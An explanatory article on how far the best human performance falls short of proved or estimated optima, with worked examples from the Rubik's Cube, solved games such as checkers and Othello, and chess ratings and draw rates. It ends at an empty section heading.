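# Headroom between human performance and theoretical optima: games, senses, materials, computation, mathematics and judgement

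## What headroom is and how it can be measured

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. In tic-tac-toe that distance is zero, because an attentive adult can hold any opponent to a draw, however intelligent. Teaching material from the University of Northern Iowa describes how children learn the game. They miss the diagonals at first, then learn to block but overlook their own chances to win while doing so, and only later begin to set up two threats at once.

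Some people are better than others at forecasting which countries will be at war five years from now, and researchers can score their forecasts afterwards. But nobody knows how accurate the best possible forecast from today's evidence would be, so nobody can say how close the best forecasters are to it.

The ceiling of a task is the best performance possible under stated rules or physical laws. A task saturates when further skill or intelligence no longer improves the measured result, and it has a surplus when there is still a lot of headroom above the best human performance. The ceiling applies only to the task as the rules define it. A tic-tac-toe player who may also distract, bribe or tire out the opponent is doing a different task, and nobody has worked out its ceiling.

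Some people expect the returns to greater intelligence to run out near human level, so that a much cleverer machine would do little better than people on most tasks. Others think most real tasks are too large and irregular for people to know where the returns stop, and expect large gains beyond human level.

### Three yardsticks

The easiest way to measure headroom is to compare the best human with a stronger player. If a program beats the best human at a game, the headroom is at least the gap between them. It may be much larger, since the program could also be far from perfect. This method works only once somebody has built such a program. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) put the strongest Go programs at novice level, so by this method the best Go players of 1994 had no measurable headroom. Programs now beat every human player under the same rules,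 so the headroom already existed in 1994.

A physical limit, by contrast, gives an upper bound on the ceiling. No eye can detect less than a single photon, and no message can travel faster than light. The bound can be very loose, because it may lie far beyond what any real device could reach.

A proved optimum leaves no such slack, and the Rubik's Cube shows how people arrive at one. The Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, and mathematicians wanted to know the smallest number of face turns that is enough to solve any of them. By 1980 they had a lower bound from simple counting. Each extra turn multiplies the number of distinct sequences by a little over 13, so there are only about 2 × 10^19 sequences of 17 turns or fewer. That is too few to reach every arrangement, so at least one must need 18 turns or more. Upper bounds came from solving methods, because a method that always finishes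 within a given number of turns proves that number is enough. In July 1981 Morwen Thistlethwaite proved that 52 turns are enough.

The two bounds took another 29 years to meet. In January 1995 Michael Reid proved both that 29 turns always suffice and that one arrangement, the "superflip", needs 20. Others gradually lowered the upper bound, and Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and colleagues (2010), in *God's Number is 20*, brought it down to 20 with a calculation that would take a good desktop computer about 35 years. They split the arrangements into 2.2 billion sets and used the Cube's symmetries to reduce the number of sets they had to solve to 56 million. Because Reid had shown that 20 turns are sometimes necessary, they needed only to find any solution of 20 turns or fewer for each arrangement rather than the shortest one, which a computer can do roughly 10,000 times faster on random arrangements.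 The proof is still hard to repeat, and Merino and Subercaseaux, in *A Demigod's Number for the Rubik's Cube*, give that as their reason for offering a new way to prove a much weaker bound of 36.

The methods for solving a Rubik's Cube that most people can memorise usually take more than 40 turns. In the competition event where entrants look for the shortest solution they can find, the best average over three attempts is 19.00 turns, which Brian Johnson set in May 2026 with solutions of 17, 18 and 22. It is fairer to compare this record with the average shortest solution of a randomly scrambled Cube than with the worst case, because few scrambles need that many turns. Kociemba (2018), in *Two-Phase-Algorithm and God's Algorithm*, reports that the shortest solutions to 100,000 random arrangements averaged about 17.7 turns. The record is about 1.3 turns, or 7%, above that average.

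That 7% is a rough estimate, because it comes from only three scrambles, which may have been easier or harder than average. A record is also a person's best performance. The World Cube Association lists Johnson's two completed solutions in the final of the same competition at 24 and 25 turns. The record for a single attempt is an even worse guide. It is 16 turns, which is below the average optimum, and by Kociemba's figures only about three random arrangements in a hundred have a solution that short, so setting it took a favourable scramble as well as skill.

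### What it means to solve a game

A game without chance or hidden information is called solved when someone has proved its optimum. Allis distinguished three quite different meanings of the term.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has proved what the result would be if both sides played perfectly. The proof need not include a method for playing perfectly. Allis's example is Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to join a different pair of opposite edges. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never harms its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they were second. If the strategy ever required a cell that the extra stone already filled, the first player could place another stone anywhere. Both players would then win, which is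 impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy. The proof holds for every board size but does not identify a winning move.

To weakly solve a game, someone must find a strategy that secures at least the proved result for either side from the starting position. Allis points out that a player who has weakly solved tic-tac-toe only has to draw every game, even after the opponent blunders. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six high and try to line up four. James Allen solved it in 1988, and Allis did so independently, publishing 15 days later. The first player can win by starting in the centre, though against the best defence the win comes only with the 41st of 42 discs. A program that knows this strategy has solved the game in Allis's sense but might still show no skill when it plays second, because the second player's proved result is a loss.

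A strong solution covers every legal position, including those that only bad play can reach. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) provides one for Connect Four as a complete look-up table. The program first works forward from the empty board and collects every position that can arise after each number of discs, from one to 42. Then it works backwards from the end. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a draw if no move does that but some move leads to a draw, and a loss otherwise. The run took 47 hours on one processor core, and the table takes up 89.6 gigabytes.

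The gap between Allis's weak and strong senses is wide, and Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, proposes a halfway point. This solution covers every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly, which is all a perfect program needs to answer any human mistake. For Connect Four, it involves more than 9,000 times fewer positions than the strong solution. This reduction determines what is feasible in larger games. For Othello on a reduced 6 × 6 board, Takizawa completed the semi-strong solution, whereas an attempt to list all the positions ran out of storage after passing four trillion.

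Allis also requires that a solution run on "reasonable resources", meaning something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes a move. Without that condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, because a program that searches every possible game would solve it, and such a program is easy to write.

Solving a game establishes the best possible score against a perfect opponent. The best possible score against a fallible opponent may be higher, and a weak solution does not help find it. Similarly, in poker, the strategy that no opponent can beat usually does not win the most money from a weak player.

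### The Elo scale

Where nobody has solved a game, players can still measure themselves against each other. The usual scale for this is the work of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master. It converts the difference between two ratings, D, into the stronger player's expected score, E, which is the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

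E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For D = 200 the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. For D = 400 it is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. The stronger player is then expected to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and each further 400 points of rating difference multiplies that ratio by ten. The formula does not separate wins from draws, so an expected score of 0.75 fits both a player who wins three games in four and loses the fourth and a player who wins half the games and draws the rest.

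The chess rating scale has no natural zero and no top. The World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), calls it "an arbitrary one" in its rating regulations. When one player wins every game against another, FIDE treats the gap between them as indeterminate and enters it as a notional 800 points. Ratings are also valid only within the pool of players who produced them.

Large rating gaps also depend on the assumed curve. FIDE uses a printed table, and *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older part of its handbook, describes the formula above as a close approximation to that table. This is fair for ordinary differences, but the two differ more for lopsided results. A score of 99% corresponds to 677 points in the table and about 798 by the formula. If an engine is rated several hundred points above the best human, some of those points may come from the choice of curve.

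Elo ratings also have a problem near a ceiling. A player who never loses scores at least half the points against everybody, so no opponent can earn a higher rating from their games together. Two careful adults playing tic-tac-toe have equal ratings, and a perfect machine playing against them would have the same rating. If perfect play in a game leads to a draw, a shrinking Elo gap at the top may mean that the players are approaching perfection, or only that results have become a poor measure of the remaining differences in skill.

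### Why the unit matters

The same gap can look large in one unit and small in another, and the Cube is again an example. In October 2026 Xuanyi Geng solved it in 2.51 seconds, the fastest time by a human. A student-built robot had already solved it in 0.103 seconds, according to Purdue University's *Purdue ECE students shatter Guinness World Record for fastest puzzle cube-solving robot* (2025).

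| Measure | Best human | Comparison | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, average of three solutions | 19.00 | 17.7 (average optimum) | 1.3 turns | 1.07 |
| Time for one solution | 2.51 s | 0.103 s (robot) | 2.4 s | 24 |

The best human Rubik's Cube solvers are close to perfect when measured by number of turns, but 24 times slower than a machine when measured by time. The machine's time is not a theoretical optimum, and the official robot record fell by a factor of three in a year, from the 0.305 seconds that Mitsubishi Electric engineers set in May 2024.

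Even the proved optimum depends on a convention. The figure of 20 applies when any twist of a face counts as one turn. Some early Cube mathematicians preferred to count a half turn as two, and *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* reports that the worst arrangement needs 26 turns on that count.

Shares of results have a similar weakness, because they depend on how much play goes into each result. A player with a 200-point Elo advantage takes 76% of the points over single games. If the same two players play a 25-game match, with no draws and each game independent, the same difference in skill gives the stronger player more than a 99% chance of winning the match.

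The better unit depends on what the result is for. Geng takes 2.4 seconds longer than the robot to solve one Cube. If both kept up their record pace for a million Cubes, Geng would need 29 days and the robot 29 hours.

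## Checkers: a solved game and the best human who played it

In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proved that a draw is the best result either player can guarantee in checkers. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician and the strongest human player on record, lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years.

Checkers, which the British call draughts, uses 32 squares of an 8 × 8 board. Each player starts with 12 men, which move one square diagonally forward. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king and can also move backwards. Pieces capture by jumping over an enemy piece, and a player who can capture must do so. A player with no pieces or no legal move loses.

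### A proof from both ends

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) puts the number of possible positions at about 5 × 10^20. Even with excellent compression, a table of all the results would need around a billion gigabytes, so the team searched backwards from the end of the game and forwards from the start until the two searches met.

The backward search began with a single piece on the board, where the side that owns the piece has won. The program then worked out the result of every two-piece position from the positions one move later, as Böck's did for Connect Four. Because checkers positions can repeat, it went over them until it found no more wins or losses, then labelled the rest as draws. It could then move on to three pieces, since any capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, which it had already labelled.

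The team started in 1989 and needed seven years to cover every position with up to eight pieces. After they restarted in 2001, the same work took a month. By 2005 they had the result of each of the 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Some of these endings are far beyond human calculation. In one ten-piece position, the win takes 279 moves to demonstrate, counting each player's turn as one move.

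The forward search had to cover only some of the possible lines of play. To prove that Black can at least draw, it needed one good move for Black in each position, but had to consider every possible White reply. A second proof with the roles reversed shows that White can at least draw too. If a player who does not have to capture has eight moves to choose from, and a game has 47 such turns, a complete search would cover 8^47 lines of play, or about 3 × 10^42. Considering every move for only one side reduces this to its square root, roughly 10^21.

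That was still too many to search, but compulsory captures soon remove pieces from the board, and once only ten remain the program can look up the result in the databases. The forward search therefore had to examine only about 10^14 positions. Together, the search and the databases cover at most about one in 3.5 million of the positions in the game.

It was hard to know in advance which positions those would be. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, had estimated that a proof might need as few as 10^9 positions if the program always tried the right move first. In practice, one program kept track of the unfinished proof and sent the most useful positions to about 50 computers. Each computer first ran Chinook, the team's checkers-playing program, for about 15 seconds. If that did not settle the position, the computer spent another 100 seconds running a second program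 designed for proofs. At first the managing program treated any position with a large enough advantage as won. Once the proof held on that assumption, the program raised the threshold and repeated the proof, until it relied only on proved results.

The team needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings to prove that checkers is a draw. Black has seven possible first moves. For one of them, the team examined all seven White replies. One reply gives exactly a draw and the other six give Black at least a draw, so this first move leads to a draw. For each of the other six first moves, they needed only one White reply that prevents a Black win. In five cases they chose a reply that forces Black to capture, which left a single continuation to check. In the last case the forcing reply looked bad for White, so they chose one that doesn't force a capture and checked all seven of Black's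 continuations.

A calculation this long could contain errors. The team checked its results for consistency and argued that a single wrong value 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the result at the start. They also compared the main lines with published human analysis and found no errors in the computer's analysis. The result matched the draw that grandmasters had expected for decades.

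### Tinsley against Chinook

Sources count Tinsley's losses differently. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, lists seven in the last 45 years of his life, across thousands of games of all kinds. The University of Alberta's *Marion Tinsley* lists nine since 1954, and the mathematician James Propp, in *Chinook*, also lists nine, in more than a thousand tournament games. On any of these counts, he lost fewer than one game in a hundred. He also won often, with nine wins and 23 draws in his 1989 title defence against Paul Davis.

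Chinook earned the right to challenge for the world title by finishing second to Tinsley in the 1990 US Open. The checkers federations refused to let a program play for a human title, so Tinsley resigned his title to play Chinook. He had beaten Chinook in a 14-game exhibition match in 1990, with one win and 13 draws. In London in August 1992, he won the official match by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

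Schaeffer goes through the London match game by game in *Man Versus Machine*. The table lists the six decisive games and one draw in which Tinsley missed a win.

| Game | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tinsley won | Chinook followed a weak line from a published book, then chose a losing move when another would have drawn |
| 7 | Draw | Tinsley had a winning position and missed the winning move |
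| 8 | Chinook won | Tinsley chose a move that seemed to simplify the game over a much better one |
| 14 | Chinook won | Tinsley made a mistake in an even position |
| 18 | Tinsley won | Chinook froze in a drawn position and its team resigned the game |
| 25 | Tinsley won | Chinook ran out of stored openings early and defended badly |
| 39 | Tinsley won | Chinook's team, one game behind with two to play, had set it to avoid simple draws, and it took a risk that failed |

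Tinsley therefore made serious errors in at least three of the 39 games, only two of which he lost. He may have made another in game 1, which was drawn. After the match, the team found that the draw had depended on wrong values in some of Chinook's endgame databases.

Analysis also confirmed a judgement Tinsley made in the 1990 exhibition match. Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley told him he would regret it. Chinook's search, 20 moves deep, rated its position as the better one. Tinsley later wrote that by the next move he had seen to the end of the game. Chinook would have had to search about 60 moves ahead to find that it was losing. Schaeffer and Lake later proved that the move lost and that another would have drawn.

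The rematch took place in Boston in August 1994. The first six games were draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because of ill health. Doctors diagnosed cancer a week later, and he died in April 1995. Chinook became champion by forfeit, so the match did not show which was better. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player.

### How a near-perfect record was possible

A checkers player can be in a clearly worse position and still draw. Chinook measured advantages in points, each a hundredth of a checker, and Schaeffer considered a 50-point disadvantage serious. In game 32 of the London match Chinook was 54 points behind and drew. In game 26 it was 53 points ahead, and Tinsley drew. Many inaccuracies therefore don't change a good player's result. Draws are so common among experts that tournament organisers choose the first three moves by lot, and each pair of opponents plays the same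 opening twice, once from each side.

The rules also make checkers easier to calculate than chess. A player usually has fewer moves to consider, and a compulsory capture may leave only one, so a strong player can follow some lines a long way ahead. But endings with few pieces can still be very difficult. Propp describes one with three pieces on each side in which one player must find 40 accurate moves to reach an easy win.

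Players could also memorize much of the opening. Tinsley, who reportedly studied checkers for eight hours a day as a young man, could recite games from the 1940s with the opponent, date or place. Propp tells how the young Tinsley interrupted a game with William Ryan, one of the leading authorities of the time, to point out that Ryan had just entered a losing line that Ryan himself had published.

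This shared knowledge was good but not perfect. When Schaeffer's team checked a library of 60,000 opening positions by computer, they made hundreds of corrections to the published literature. In his 2007 talk *One Jump Ahead*, Schaeffer mentions a position that human analysts had considered a win for 100 years, but which the database showed was a draw.

### What an unbeaten record can hide

A losing mistake appears in a player's record only if the opponent finds the right reply. According to Schaeffer, most of Tinsley's opponents over 45 years played for a draw. Such safe play rarely tests a champion. Chinook, unlike them, took risks against him. Tinsley, who had grown bored with human opponents, said that playing the program made him feel young again.

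Later checks of old games have found moves that top players and analysts missed. The Checker Maven's *The Legendary Tinsley* (2007) revisits the title match that Tinsley won against Walter Hellman. The first 24 games were draws, and analysts had accepted that Hellman lost the next one with his 13th move. Ed Gilbert, who wrote the checkers program KingsRow, checked the game with a ten-piece database and found that the position was still a draw until Hellman missed a saving move five moves later. The Checker Maven's *Did Willie Ryan Make A Blunder That Cost Him The World Championship?* reports that Ryan had two drawing moves at a critical point in a title game and played neither. He and other experts apparently missed this even when they analysed the game afterwards.

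These examples come from games that somebody thought worth checking, so they cannot show how often top players make errors. Tinsley's results against Chinook are a better guide. He lost two of his 59 match games against it, or 3.4%, several times his rate against people. Two losses are very little evidence, and he was in his sixties at the time, but we would expect a higher rate against Chinook if human opponents had failed to exploit some of his errors.

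The same 59 games give a rough estimate of Tinsley's headroom. The best possible average score against a perfect player is half a point per game. If Tinsley's five wins over Chinook count as draws, he scored 28.5 points from 59 games, or 0.483 per game. The shortfall of 0.017 is worth about 12 Elo points. The true figure is probably larger, because Chinook was not perfect in the early 1990s and a stronger opponent would have set him harder problems.

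Stronger programs could not get much better results against a player like Tinsley. In the mid-1990s, the American Checker Federation rated Chinook at 2712 and the best human, Ron King, at 2632, a difference that predicts a score of only about 61% for Chinook. A program can do better against people who make mistakes if it chooses the drawing moves that are hardest to answer. Schaeffer and Lake added this method to Chinook, and it turned several drawn tournament games into wins.

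### Othello

In October 2023, Othello became the second widely played game of this size with a proved result. Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that perfect play leads to a draw, as human experts had predicted. Two players, one using black discs and the other white, take turns placing them on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

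Othello has around 10^28 possible positions, and the backward method that worked for checkers does not suit it. A checkers board empties during play, so there are relatively few positions near the end. An Othello board fills up, and there are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, ways to colour a full one. Takizawa relied on forward search alone, in stages:

1. List all the positions that can arise after ten moves, treating mirror images and rotations as the same. There are about 3 million.
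2. Estimate the result of each with Edax, a strong Othello program, and choose 2,587 positions whose estimates, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw.
3. Follow those positions forward to the point where 36 squares are empty, and use a modified Edax to play them out to the end.
4. Where a result differs from the estimate, work out which further positions the proof needs and solve those too.

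All 2,587 estimates proved correct. The work involved solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Edax searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions to do this, at most about one in 6.5 billion of the positions in the game. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, checked the changes to his program and approved them in the online discussion *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023).

Like the checkers proof, this is a weak solution, so Takizawa's program never loses but may not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Takizawa's later semi-strong solution would exploit such mistakes, but it covers only the 6 × 6 board.

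There is much less evidence about how close the best human players come to perfect play in Othello than in checkers. Takizawa used a collection of 61,549 recorded games only to choose between positions with equal estimates, not to count the players' mistakes. The best-known comparison is a 1997 match in which the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. Since perfect play leads to a draw, Murakami must have made at least one losing mistake in every game, whereas Tinsley lost only two of his 39 games in London.

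Part of this difference comes from the rules. On a full Othello board, a player needs 32 discs to draw and loses with 31, whereas a checkers player can often draw when half a checker behind. Murakami's 6–0 defeat may therefore mean that he was further from perfect play than Tinsley, or only that smaller errors are enough to lose at Othello.

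## Chess: how close the best play is to perfect play

Nobody has solved chess, and the method that solved checkers cannot solve it. That method relied on compulsory captures, which quickly reduce the game to the ten pieces that its databases covered. In chess, captures are optional and the game starts with 32 pieces. The largest tablebases, which hold the exact result of every position with few enough pieces, stop at seven. Researchers therefore have to estimate how close the best players are to perfect play from the players' results and the quality of their moves.

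Draws are the main evidence of how close the best play is to perfect play. A player wins by attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Otherwise, the players may agree to a draw, and either can claim one when the same position comes up three times or when 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) opens with a passage in which Wilhelm Steinitz, who became the first world champion in 1886, wrote that all experts already conceded this. If they are right, the draw rate should rise towards 100% as players get closer to perfect play.

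### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

Correspondence players never meet. They send each other moves through a server, or in earlier decades by post, and can think about a single move for days or weeks. The rules also let them use engines freely. The world championship finals are therefore the best record of what people can achieve with strong engines and plenty of time. Everyone in a final plays everyone else once, so 17 players make 136 games. The CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, gives the results of the first 32 finals, of which these are a selection:

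| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 120 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |

Fewer than half of the games were drawn in each of the first 15 correspondence chess world finals, and more than half have been drawn in every final since. Jon Edwards describes the change from a player's view in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In 1996, when the engines available to the public were too weak to affect play much, he won a North American tournament with nine more wins than losses. He won the 32nd world final with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's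 clerical error.

The dip in draws after the 30th final is misleading. In the 32nd, 17 games had a winner, but one player lost 13 of them and seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, often in satisfactory positions. The Spectator counted only one ordinary win among the 120 games that did not involve him.

No game in the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, was won through play. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died during the event, and ten of his opponents were awarded wins as a result. The other 126 games were draws. Tani (2025) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that those ten opponents now share the world title, because no other result separated the players.

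The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players, because the organisers could not find 17 who had qualified and were willing to play. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), about 57 of its 105 games (54%) had finished by 23 August 2026, and all of them were draws. The unfinished games may be slightly more likely to have a winner, because two players can agree to a draw early, whereas a player in trouble has good reason to keep going.

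Top-level correspondence chess has little headroom left, and its organisers are looking for new ways to tell players apart. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate in many correspondence tournaments at around 98% and describes a 13-player tournament, planned to start in November 2025, to test a finer scoring system. The system, invented by Venceslav Rutar, would score a win 5–0, an equal draw 2–2, and a draw in which one side has more material 3–1. One reader objected that the side with more material does not always have the better winning chances. If so, the new system would restore some headroom, but partly by rewarding a different skill.

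### Face-to-face chess

Draws have also become more common in games played face to face, against the clock and without help, but they are still much rarer than in correspondence chess. Steinitz won his title in a 20-game match in which 75% of games had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches between 2013 and 2021, fewer than 25% of games did. The Spectator attributes the difference to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

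More recent events have had slightly lower draw rates than Carlsen's matches. The 2024 title match had nine draws in 14 games, or 64%. The 2026 Candidates Tournament, which chose the next challenger, had 38 in 56 games, or 68%, about the same rate as the 20th correspondence final, which began in 2004. Javokhir Sindarov won the Candidates and then met the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, in a 14-game match in Geneva. After ten games, on 6 December 2026, Sindarov led by two wins to none with eight draws.

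Draws are partly a result of skill, but players can also choose openings that make a draw likely. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) describes the first game in Geneva, in which the players traded queens early in a line known for its wide drawing margin. Sindarov said afterwards that he was happy to play something solid in his first title game. Players have more reason to avoid draws in the Candidates, because only first place earns a title match and a player who has fallen behind gains little from another draw.

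A draw between people can also contain serious mistakes. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) goes through the tenth game in Geneva move by move. Sindarov played an inaccurate move that let Gukesh give up a rook for a less valuable piece and get a dangerous attack. Eight moves later, Gukesh missed a pawn move that would have given him his largest advantage of the match. Sindarov then gained a slight advantage but could not use it, and the game ended in a draw by perpetual check.

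### Engine against engine

Chess engines now draw almost every game they play against each other from the normal starting position, even when they play fast. In November 2025, Uski's *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2* reported 100-game matches between two recent versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. The engines drew 98% of the games with one minute per player and 0.6 seconds added for each move, and all of them with twice as much time.

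The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) makes its engines start from risky, unbalanced openings, because a tournament in which almost every game was drawn could not rank them. In a balanced position, an engine can make several small errors and still draw. If one side is already close to losing, the same errors can decide the game. As in checkers tournaments, each pair of engines plays an opening twice, once from each side.

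These paired games also test whether the engines play perfectly. Each opening has only one correct result, so two perfect players would always split the pair 1–1, with either two draws or a win each. If one engine wins the pair, at least one of the games must contain a move that changed the result. TCEC's final matches usually have a winner, so the best engines still make such mistakes, at least when they start near the border between a draw and a loss.

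A high draw rate also limits how far one player's rating can rise above another's. Suppose two players draw a share d of their games and the better player wins all the others. The better player then scores 1 − d/2 per game and the weaker one d/2. The Elo formula turns these scores into the largest possible gap:

D = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

| Draw rate | Where it occurred | Largest possible Elo gap |
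|---|---|---|
| 25.9% | 1st correspondence final | 331 |
| 67.9% | 2026 Candidates Tournament | 116 |
| 80% | First ten games of the 2026 title match | 70 |
| 93.4% | 30th correspondence final | 23 |
| 98% | Stockfish against Stockfish, one minute each | 7 |

For the tournaments, the last column shows the limit for two players who draw with each other at the overall rate. In the Geneva match, Sindarov reached the limit by winning both decisive games. With a draw rate of 80%, that amounts to a lead of 70 rating points. His official rating before the match was 72 points higher than Gukesh's.

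The limit also explains why extra computing brings smaller and smaller gains in rating. In an experiment Ferreira published in 2013, the engine Houdini played 24,000 games against itself, searching between 6 and 20 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player). Each extra half-move of search added about 66 rating points. If two engines draw 98 of every 100 games, the better one can lead by at most 7 points, and more computing will widen the gap only if it turns some of those draws into wins.

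### Rating players by their moves

Game results separate strong players poorly, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan rates them by the quality of their moves. He calls this measure an Intrinsic Performance Rating, or IPR (*Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, 2012). One advantage is a larger sample, because the 50 games a professional may play in a year contain around 1,500 significant decisions.

The calculation has four steps:

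1. An engine evaluates all the reasonable moves in each position, measuring their value in pawns. Regan used an engine called Rybka 3, searching 13 half-moves ahead, and left out the first eight moves of each game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely a player is to choose each move, given how much worse it is than the best one. The model has two adjustable numbers. One describes how well the player notices small differences between moves, and the other how reliably the player avoids bad ones.
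3. Regan adjusts the two numbers until the model matches the player's actual choices. He then works out the average error that such a player would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship events of 2005 to 2007.
4. A formula converts the average error, AE, into a rating:

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × AE

AE, the average error, is measured in pawns per move and scaled so that a given loss counts for less when one side is already well ahead. Players with official ratings around 2700 had an AE of 0.0572, for which the formula gives a rating of 3571 − 882 = 2689. Players rated around 2200 had an AE of 0.0883, which gives 2210.

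The method agrees well with official ratings on large samples. Across 21 of the strongest tournaments between 1996 and early 2012, with nearly 52,000 moves, the players had an average official rating of 2760 and an IPR of 2742. The method can also rate people who played before official ratings existed. The moves of Steinitz and his opponent in the 1886 match, taken together, give an IPR of about 2340. This is more than 400 points below the modern elite, which fits the large number of decisive games in the match.

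The intrinsic performance rating (IPR) is less reliable on small samples. In the 1984 world championship match, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had a joint IPR of 2588 over the first nine games and 3002 over the next 20, 19 of them draws. They can hardly have improved by about 400 points in a few weeks. The drawn games were shorter, with about 41 counted moves each against 65 in the first nine, and short, quiet games give players fewer chances to make mistakes. Cautious play can therefore raise both the draw rate and the IPR without any increase in skill.

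### The rating of a perfect player

A player with no errors would have an IPR of 3571, so Regan concluded in 2012 that perfect play has a rating under 3600. He also gave a separate argument based on draws. Suppose a player rated 2800 draws one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. The player then averages 0.01 points per game and the opponent 0.99. The Elo formula gives a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.99/0.01), or 798 points, so the perfect player's rating is at most about 3600.

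The argument depends heavily on the figure of one in fifty, which is a guess. Nobody has seen a 2800 player face a perfect one. Other guesses lead to very different limits:

| Draws by a 2800 player against a perfect one | Score per game | Gap | Limit on the perfect player's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.05 | 512 | about 3310 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.01 | 798 | about 3600 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.001 | 1,200 | about 4000 |
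| 1 in 5,000 | 0.0001 | 1,600 | about 4400 |

The limit also depends on the curve used to convert scores into rating gaps. FIDE's printed table gives smaller gaps for lopsided scores, which would lower the limit for one draw in fifty to about 3480.

Regan later doubted the other half of his case. In *A Strange Horizon* (2019), he repeated the fit with more than 10.6 million moves, and a straight line now put zero error at a rating below 3300. Engines already had ratings above 3400, so they appeared to be better than perfect. A curve fitted the data better and put zero error at about 3500.

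By 2025 Regan had concluded that the data could not determine the rating of perfect play. In University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), the notes of a seminar he taught, a straight-line fit to games from the second half of 2024 gives a player with zero error a rating of only 3193. The engine that grades the moves has to work quickly, and Regan puts its strength in that mode at about 3100 to 3200, so zero error only means always agreeing with an engine of that strength. He trusts the method up to about 3100, which is enough to tell people from engines but not to find the rating of perfect play.

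In the same notes, Regan applies the argument from draws to an engine instead of a human. He considers it plausible that Stockfish 17 would score at least 25% against any opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. A 25% score corresponds to a rating gap of just under 200 points, which would mean that no player could be rated above the 3800s. For this to hold, the engine would have to vary its moves slightly at random, because an opponent who knew exactly what it would play could steer the game towards its mistakes. Regan gives 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for the rating of perfect play.

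In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026), co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, estimates the ceiling on ratings at 4000, the top of that range. He argues that chess is a draw, so a strong enough player can hold any opponent to one, as in tic-tac-toe. This implies that a ceiling exists but not where it is, so 4000 is only his estimate. By the table above, it would mean that a 2800 player draws one game in 500 against perfect play. Around 2010, one of his readers had estimated the ceiling at 3700 to 3800 by projecting how draws between engines increased with their ratings and thinking time.

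Some extrapolations go much higher. A straight line through the draw rates of humans and engines at different ratings reaches 100% at a rating of about 5240. Extending the gain of 66 points per half-move in Ferreira's experiment to a search of 80 half-moves, long enough to see the end of most games, gives nearly 6900. Extending it to 128 half-moves, the average game length in one large collection of computer games, gives about 10,000. This method is unreliable because its answer changes by 3,000 points with the assumed length of games. Both methods also assume that a trend continues in a straight line up to the ceiling, but each extra half-move must add fewer points as more of the games become draws.

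A perfect player's rating also depends on how it chooses among moves that preserve the result. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens the result, but in a drawn position many moves may meet that condition. A player that chose among them at random might open by pushing a pawn at the edge of the board. It would never lose to Stockfish but would rarely beat it, so after many games against Stockfish its rating would be only slightly above Stockfish's. A perfect player that always chose the drawing move that was hardest to answer would win more often and have a higher rating.

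Even with this much uncertainty, the best human is clearly far from perfect play. Carlsen's rating was 2840 in January 2026. If a perfect player is rated 3500, Carlsen would draw about one game in 23 against it and lose the rest. If a perfect player is rated 4000, he would draw about one in 400. If Regan's assumption about Stockfish is right, the engine is within 200 points of perfect play.

### How much the draws can prove

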